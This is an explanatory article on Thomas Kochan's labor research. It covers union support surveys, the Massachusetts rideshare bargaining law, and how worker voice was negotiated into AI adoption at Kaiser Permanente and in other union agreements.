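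In *Report on Worker Organizing Landscape in US* (2022), Kochan, Fine and colleagues reviewed a decade of organizing and concluded that strikes and union drives were showing the public how hard the election rules make it to form a union. In a 2024 report for the Economic Policy Institute, John Ahlquist, Jacob Grumbach and Kochan compared six surveys that asked nonunion workers how they would vote in a union election. Opponents outnumbered supporters by nearly 2.4 to 1 in 1977, but in 2022, in five industries known for low wages, supporters outnumbered opponents by 1.4 to 1.

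But "don't know" was the most common answer in three of the four most recent surveys. Ahlquist, Grumbach and Kochan call these workers the "union curious". When they asked some of the undecided in 2022 which way they leaned, over 80% said they were truly uncertain. The trend is partly due to how the surveys were done, since people may choose "don't know" more readily on a screen than in front of an interviewer, and the 2022 sample did not represent the whole workforce.

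These results weaken Kochan's earlier estimate that over half the workforce would like a union. The 2017 survey behind it offered no "don't know" option, so the 48% support it found probably includes many people with no settled view. An organizer might see these undecided workers as an opportunity. Over 40% of nonunion workers aged 30 and under supported a union in 2022, compared with 32% of older ones, and more than 45% of the younger group were undecided. Support was also higher among workers who reported problems at work. The predicted chance of a yes vote was 60% for a worker who reported four recent problems and 30% for one who reported none.

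The report called for much more spending on organizing and for alternatives to unionizing one site at a time, such as industry standards boards and employer agreements to stay neutral. *What It Takes to Form a Union* (Kochan and Ahlquist, October 2024) gave workers practical advice on the existing process, from the first signed cards to the employer's likely resistance.

### The Massachusetts rideshare law

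That same month Kochan endorsed a ballot measure to let Uber and Lyft drivers in Massachusetts bargain as a sector. Companies treat the drivers as independent contractors, whom the NLRA does not cover. In CommonWealth Beacon's *Vote yes to let workers in the rideshare sector unionize*, he argued that sectoral bargaining suited them because many drive for more than one app. Paying more would not put any company at a competitive disadvantage, and later entrants would have to meet the same terms. Drivers could also gain a say over the algorithms that govern their work.

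The state had already settled with the companies that summer. The settlement gave drivers $32.50 an hour, but only while they had a passenger, and kept them as contractors for at least five years, according to GBH's *Question 3 explaining the push to let rideshare drivers unionize* (2024). Kochan called the settlement "a floor, not a ceiling".

The Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth's *Question 3* explains how the law works. An "active driver" is one who has completed more than the median number of rides in the past six months, so about half of all drivers qualify. A union with signed cards from 5% of active drivers gets a list of all active drivers. With cards from 25%, it can become the exclusive representative of every driver in the state, and the companies must bargain with it, separately or together. Drivers who made at least 100 trips in the previous quarter vote on any agreement.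 If they approve it and the state's secretary of labor then consents, it takes effect for three years.

State approval is meant to protect the agreement from antitrust suits, because contractors count as separate businesses and businesses may not normally fix prices together. It also leaves the law subject to the "slow and uncertain political processes" that Kochan hoped direct negotiation would avoid.

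Voters passed the measure by 1,771,750 to 1,504,674, or 54.1% to 45.9%, according to the Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth's *Summary of Question 3*. Opponents had argued that it would raise fares and let a small minority unionize everyone. In *Rideshare Roadblocks Could Destroy Successful Platforms Like Uber and Lyft*, the Heritage Foundation calculated that 25% of half the drivers, or 12.5% of the total, could bind the rest without an election. The objection is fair, but the vote on the contract partly addresses it, and no driver has to pay dues. However, voluntary dues may leave the union as short of income as the newer worker groups.

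On May 22, 2026, the state certified the App Drivers Union, an affiliate of SEIU and the Machinists that represents more than 70,000 drivers. The union called this the largest private-sector recognition since Ford's autoworkers organized in 1941, according to Axios' *Mass. rideshare drivers unionize in U.S. first* (2026). Talks began in August. *Rideshare drivers plan rally amid Uber, Lyft contract talks* (Solis, 2026) reported that by November 17 the two sides had tentatively agreed on grievances and arbitration but had not yet discussed pay. They disagreed over deactivation, the companies' power to shut a driver out of the app. Some drivers said they had failed the app's facial recognition check after shaving. Lyft said that drivers should have "meaningful recourse" but that it must be able to act quickly on serious safety concerns.

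Since November 18, either side has been able to ask for a mediator. If 30 days of mediation produce no agreement, either can ask for arbitrators to decide the terms. The Massachusetts Department of Labor Relations' *Rideshare Driver Unionization* explains that drivers must first vote on whether to go to arbitration or remove the union. The law thus includes the first-contract arbitration that Kochan wants nationally, but the union must risk being voted out to get it.

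Some of the sharpest criticism comes from within the labor movement. The Teamsters opposed the measure because they want drivers to become employees, with a minimum wage and other employee rights. California adopted a similar law in 2025. Nicole Moore, president of the Rideshare Drivers Union there, told Phenomenal World that bargaining would not solve the pay problem. Her union estimates that California drivers take home about $6.20 an hour after expenses and waiting time. A 30% raise would bring that to $8.06, less than half the state's minimum wage of $16.90.

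Supporters answer that drivers have already lost the fight over employee status in most states. They can also point to home care workers, many of whom won bargaining rights while remaining contractors. On the West Coast these workers once earned about the minimum wage, and their unions have since won or are seeking $25 an hour. But public money pays for much home care, so those unions could lobby for higher pay, while Uber and Lyft drivers have to win it from the companies.

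### Preemption and the bills in Congress

Massachusetts could act only because the drivers fall outside the NLRA. The Act generally preempts, or overrides, state laws on union organizing and bargaining for the workers it covers. David Madland of the Center for American Progress, an advocate of sectoral bargaining, notes in Bloomberg Law's *Uber Drivers Seek Voter Approval to Unionize in Massachusetts* that states can set up such systems only for workers the Act excludes. These include contractors, farmworkers and domestic workers. A state could not do the same for supermarket cashiers, although it could raise their minimum wage through a wage board. If the Teamsters won employee status for drivers under the federal Act, the drivers would lose their place in the Massachusetts system.

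Clean Slate would make federal labor law a minimum that states could exceed. This change would also require an act of Congress. Block and Nayak (2026), in *Leveraging the Laboratories of Democracy to Empower Workers*, suggest that states pass some reforms now and write others to take effect only if the NLRA is no longer in force.

The unions' main federal bill, the Protecting the Right to Organize Act, dates from 2019. It passed the House in 2021 but had still not passed the Senate in May 2026, when 5.9% of private-sector workers were union members. Both this bill and the narrower Faster Labor Contracts Act, sponsored by Republican Josh Hawley, would provide for first-contract arbitration. The Heritage Foundation opposes Hawley's bill and prefers the National Right to Work Act and the Employee Rights Act. Neither the unions' bill nor Hawley's would create sectoral bargaining, works councils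 or worker seats on company boards.

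## Worker voice in decisions about AI, 2023 to 2026

With federal law unchanged, Kochan turned to the more practical question of at which stages of AI adoption workers should have a say. In 2023, MIT's president and provost invited him to examine generative AI, which produces text, images or code. His main answer came in *Bringing Worker Voice Into Generative AI* (Kochan, Armstrong and colleagues, 2023), which drew on more than 50 interviews with developers, executives, union leaders, officials and researchers. Two years later, Kochan watched the health care company Kaiser Permanente and a group of its unions negotiate an agreement along similar lines.

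### The four-phase framework

The framework divides the adoption of a technology into four phases and involves workers in each. Workers first help define the problem the technology should solve, then help design the tool and the work around it. In the third phase, they get training. In the fourth, people whose jobs change or disappear get a fair transition, for instance through retraining, the chance to bid for new jobs, severance pay or a share of the gains.

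Employers often consult workers only after the problem has been chosen, although that choice strongly influences whether AI will help workers or replace them. One interviewee described a colleague who built a better tool for detecting breast cancer and could not understand why hospitals would not adopt it, since it could replace all the radiologists. The radiologists were not interested. An investor described the vast majority of AI development as labor-replacing. Kochan and colleagues concluded that AI is more likely to support workers when a wider range of people choose the problems. The interviews make this plausible, but they don't compare projects that involved workers early with projects that did not.

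Kochan thinks generative AI is well suited to ideas from workers because it is cheap to try. A company has to spend heavily on robots or electronic medical records before workers can use them, whereas anyone with a laptop or phone can experiment with a chatbot. Some of the companies in the study collected ideas through staff forums or gave employees an in-house version of ChatGPT. One startup's marketing tool came out of an internal hackathon, even though the company had worried that generative AI would distract it from its main product.

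Experiments by workers are also useful because the same tool can help with one task and do harm in another. The paper cites a trial at a consulting firm in which AI improved performance by 40% on a product development task and reduced it by 23% on a business problem. People who do a job every day are well placed to discover such differences. But they may have no influence over which ideas get funded, because in some firms a central group decides.

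Interviewees also described obstacles. A developer at a large AI company said "there's just no time" to design tools with workers. Some workers did not trust their employer to use their input for anything but cutting their jobs. Unions also need their own expertise, and the AFL-CIO's Technology Institute had worked for several years with one of the paper's authors on an online MIT course about worker voice in technology decisions. In December 2023 the AFL-CIO and Microsoft announced a partnership in which Microsoft would explain where AI was heading and unions would connect its developers with workers.

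### Bargaining over AI at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser is a nonprofit that sells health insurance and runs its own hospitals and clinics. It has more than 240,000 employees, and the Alliance of Health Care Unions represents about 62,000 of them. In *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) describe how Kaiser and the Alliance reached their 2025 agreement on AI.

Kaiser was an unusually favorable place to try this. After a series of strikes in the 1990s, it formed a partnership with its unions in 1997 that became the largest and longest-lasting in the country. Early on, the partners agreed to protect workers from layoffs when Kaiser restructures or brings in new technology. In 2005 they created unit-based teams, in which frontline workers, managers and often doctors from the same department meet regularly to improve care and the way they work. More than 3,500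 of these teams are now active.

Kochan took part in the preparations. In the fall of 2024 he presented the four-phase framework to the Alliance's board and suggested that a separate subgroup handle AI through interest-based bargaining. He gave the same presentation to a joint committee of Kaiser managers and union leaders that December. In February 2025 he helped run workshops at a conference of about 300 union leaders and 80 Kaiser leaders. Some participants feared for their jobs, and others already used AI at work.

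Interest-based bargaining starts from the reasons behind each side's demands. The facilitators at Kaiser explained it with the example of two people who want the same orange. Arguing over who gets it means one of them loses, but if one wants the juice and the other the peel, both can have what they need. The subgroup's 17 union and 17 management representatives met six times between May and August 2025 and deliberated for more than 150 hours.

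The hardest dispute was over what it meant to involve workers early, or "at inception". The union representatives wanted workers to take part while Kaiser was still working out what the problem was. If nurses were spending two hours of each shift on notes, for example, they would be involved while Kaiser was deciding whether the cause was the software, the paperwork rules or the staffing. Some managers thought workers could realistically join no earlier than the planning of the rollout, after Kaiser had picked a product. They said that purchases involved confidential information and specialized knowledge, and that Kaiser's regions and departments often bought technology separately. One manager also warned that nobody could define "inception" precisely, so the word would lead to many grievances.

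The two sides also disagreed about who could override an AI system's recommendation. Managers pointed out that the law already makes licensed clinicians responsible for their decisions. This did not help the many Alliance members without a license, whose judgment the unions also wanted to protect. When union representatives asked for a list of the AI tools already in use, managers replied that it might not be feasible to compile one.

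The managers mainly wanted speed. Several also opposed setting up another joint committee, though they said so mostly in private. The unions proposed joining Kaiser's existing technology committees, which managers resisted, citing confidentiality and expertise. In the end, the subgroup copied a joint task force on costs that both sides regarded as a success.

### The agreement and its limits

The agreement creates a national task force of five union and five management members and gives the unit-based teams a role in proposing uses of AI. It covers some of the four phases more fully than others.

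| Phase | What the agreement provides |
|---|---|
| Defining the problem | Unit-based teams suggest problems that AI might solve, and a shared tracker records their ideas |
| Designing the tool and the work | The task force discusses planned systems that affect two or more regions, and makes recommendations |
| Training | Unit-based teams get training in innovation, and the task force identifies other needs |
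| Transition | Nothing new; the earlier protection against layoffs continues |

The task force can recommend, but management still decides. The wording on involving employees early is also loose. Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025) commits the parties to incorporating employees' input into a technology "lifecycle" that "may include" identifying the problem. Staff are to be able to intervene "as appropriate". A drafting note in the text records that the negotiators moved hiring, performance evaluation and discipline from the clause on ethical use to the list of topics the task force may discuss.

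Kochan and colleagues acknowledge that the preamble sets no clear, enforceable guardrails. Its most concrete requirement is that Kaiser inform the union, "per local practice", of new AI that monitors productivity or performance. If the two sides disagree, they must use the procedures in their local contracts. The link between the task force and the teams is also unsettled. If a team in Oregon found a good way to shorten patients' waiting times, for example, the agreement doesn't establish who would assess the idea and pass it on. The negotiators considered the regional partnership councils for this job but found them overloaded and too different from one another.

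Bargaining over pay went much worse. The Alliance unions struck for five days in October 2025. In the largest dispute that followed, a union of nurses and other clinicians in Southern California and Hawaii struck for four weeks. In February 2026 Kaiser announced that it would stop bargaining nationally and negotiate with each local union instead. The strikes did not change Kaiser's basic wage offer, and the unions settled for the raise of 21.5% over four years that it had proposed in October. The parties then attached the AI terms to each local contract and agreed to meet within 90 days of ratification to discuss how to "reconstitute" their partnership. By Kochan's definitions, the unions gained more voice at Kaiser.

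Kochan was also judging a process he had helped to shape. Once bargaining began, he and his colleagues agreed to observe without advising, although he repeated his presentation for the subgroup at both sides' request. Kaiser and the Alliance could review a draft of the report and suggest changes. The researchers disclose all of this. They sat in on the unions' private meetings but not management's, so they had to infer some of the managers' reasons.

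One case cannot establish their strongest claim, that traditional bargaining could not have produced the agreement. The long discussions probably helped, since Kaiser could have refused to discuss most technology decisions. But the unions also had decades of experience with partnership, and Kaiser was willing to discuss its plans with them.

### After ratification

The task force was due within 120 days of ratification, by the summer of 2026. In July, Kochan and his colleagues were still advising Kaiser to appoint to the task force the executives who choose its technology, few of whom had taken part in the talks. They also urged the parties to set rules soon for "shadow use", in which employees use outside AI tools on their own and may expose patients' data. The parties had not decided how to include the Coalition of Kaiser Permanente Unions, a separate group whose members would use many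 of the same systems.

Little about the implementation has become public since. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* (2026) reported in late September that Kaiser was upgrading the tracker so that the whole organization could see AI pilots. The article also says that workers were more receptive to AI when union representatives reassured them, and presents this as a finding. In the underlying report, union representatives asserted this and managers seemed to accept it, but nobody tested it.

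Other complaints about AI at Kaiser continued. The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026) reported call center nurses' complaints that monitoring tools and AI put speed and savings ahead of quality and safety. In August, Romeo's *Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients* (2026) reported workers' claims that automated triage and reduced triage staffing had led to dangerous delays and missed diagnoses. Kaiser also bargains with unions outside the Alliance, so these accounts are not evidence that the new agreement has failed. But they concern monitoring and staffing, on which the agreement promises little. An earlier study of call center workers, cited by Kochan and colleagues, similarly found that workers liked AI that helped them serve customers and disliked AI that tracked their time.

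### Other union agreements

Other unions have won firmer rules on narrower questions. The contract that the Writers Guild of America signed after its 2023 strike bars Hollywood studios from using AI in place of a credited and paid writer. A studio can give a writer an AI-generated draft, but the writer still gets the credit and normal pay. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won a requirement that studios obtain actors' consent and pay them before using digital replicas. Unions can enforce these rules, whereas the Kaiser agreement mostly creates forums for discussion. But fixed rules may date quickly, and a standing forum can respond to tools that nobody foresaw during bargaining. The studios also agreed to meet regularly with SAG-AFTRA about AI.

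The Hollywood contracts bind the studios but not the companies that build the models, as one entertainment union leader complained in the 2023 interviews. Kaiser could have some influence over those companies as a large customer. Kochan and colleagues suggest that it ask developers for tools that address problems its staff have identified, instead of choosing from what vendors offer.

UNITE HERE's agreement with the catering company Aramark sets a framework for local talks about new technology at the stadiums and convention centers Aramark serves. Pennsylvania and the Service Employees International Union agreed to a pilot project on how state employees might use AI, with an evaluation to follow. Kochan and his colleagues consider the pilot the closest parallel to Kaiser because it also covers how the work changes.

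### Nonunion workplaces

Most workers likely to encounter AI have no union to negotiate any of this. Ramamurti's *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI* cites Brookings Institution research showing that the sectors most exposed to AI have disproportionately low union membership. Insurance offices and software firms are more typical of these sectors than Kaiser hospitals are.

A nonunion firm could copy the teams, the training and the tracker. In 2023 Kochan and colleagues recommended that such firms set up advisory bodies with a representative cross-section of employees. The ban on company-dominated unions could block these bodies, however, because a committee that management creates to discuss how AI changes workloads or monitoring closely resembles the employee committees that the National Labor Relations Board struck down in the 1990s.

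The protection against layoffs would be harder to copy. A claims processor who shows her employer how AI could do half her work may be helping to eliminate her own job, so she has reason to keep the idea to herself, while workers at Kaiser have less to fear. A nonunion employer could make the same promise, but its employees would have little means of enforcing it. Kochan and his colleagues think nonunion firms can learn from the case, but they leave open what would make managers take workers' input seriously where there is no collective voice.

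### State and federal proposals

Kochan argued for state-level sectoral bargaining that would give workers a voice in all phases of AI decisions in *Building Worker Voice into AI*, an op-ed for the Center for State Labor Innovations, according to his MIT Sloan faculty page, *Thomas Kochan*. An agreement covering a whole industry could reach firms where no union has ever won an election. It would also address the worry that a company that consults its workers will fall behind rivals that don't.

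In July 2026 Harvard's Center for Labor and a Just Economy published a model law for such systems, listed in its *State and Local Labor Policy Working Paper Series*. Federal preemption, however, would prevent a state from extending such a system to most of the insurance clerks and programmers in the exposed sectors.

The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, published in November 2026, pairs sectoral bargaining with industry standard boards, which could establish new protections for workers as AI spreads. States could also set up boards for clerks and programmers. A board might, for example, require every call center to tell employees what its software records. This rule would protect workers but give them no say in which software the employer chooses. Boards can also easily stop functioning, as California's idle fast-food council shows.

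*Regulating AI in the Workplace*, from the Center for Labor and a Just Economy, goes further by urging states to create a framework for joint decision-making and oversight when employers deploy algorithmic tools. Such a framework comes closer to Kochan's first two phases than a minimum standard does. It would also be more vulnerable to a preemption challenge, because it comes close to regulating bargaining.

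The federal route avoids that problem but needs Congress. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, part of a series with the AFL-CIO's Technology Institute and two other groups, starts from the view that workers need countervailing power as employers deploy AI. The series began with unemployment insurance, which would help people who lose their jobs, whether or not they had a union. The Center for American Progress's *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* says that high union membership has sometimes not been enough to protect workers when technology changed, and that bargaining across a sector can help. If that is right, making it easier to organize one workplace at a time would not be enough, even if more workers joined unions as a result.

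### Speed and leverage

Employers object that joint decisions slow them down. Kaiser's managers argued that delay could harm patients and leave the organization behind its competitors. The union side replied that tools fail or need expensive changes when nobody has asked the staff, and managers conceded that moving too fast had costs. Both can be true, and the balance depends on the numbers. Suppose a tool would save a hospital $100,000 a month and consultation delays it by three months, at a cost of $300,000. If a failed rollout costs $1 million, the delay pays for itself only if consultation reduces the chance of failure by more than 30 percentage points:

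$300,000 ÷ $1,000,000 = 30%

The break-even point falls if consultation is quicker or failure is more expensive. Kochan and colleagues cite decades of research in industries from car manufacturing to health care that found better results when employees helped introduce new technology. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* cites research showing that AI models improve when the people who use them help develop them. Neither body of work shows how much delay is worth accepting when the tools change every few months. The Kaiser task force must assess the agreement's effectiveness, and could record how long consultation takes and how many rollouts fail.

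AI that can replace workers poses a harder problem, because a strike puts less pressure on an employer if software can carry on with some of the work. Executives interviewed in 2023 described tools that took over single tasks rather than whole jobs, but their description may not apply to later tools. Licensing rules give nurses some protection because the law still requires a clinician to make certain decisions, but no such rule protects schedulers or billing clerks at the same hospital.

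Workers can also lose leverage by taking part. The 2023 paper cites a study in which an AI system trained on the practice of experienced call center staff raised productivity by about 14%, mostly among the less experienced. The experts' knowledge was now in the software, so their employer needed them less. Kochan and his colleagues ask whether workers who supply such knowledge should be paid for it. Until a contract or a law requires such payment, a union has good reason to settle the terms of the fourth phase before its members help with the first two. At Kaiser, the protection against layoffs was in place long before the talks on AI began.
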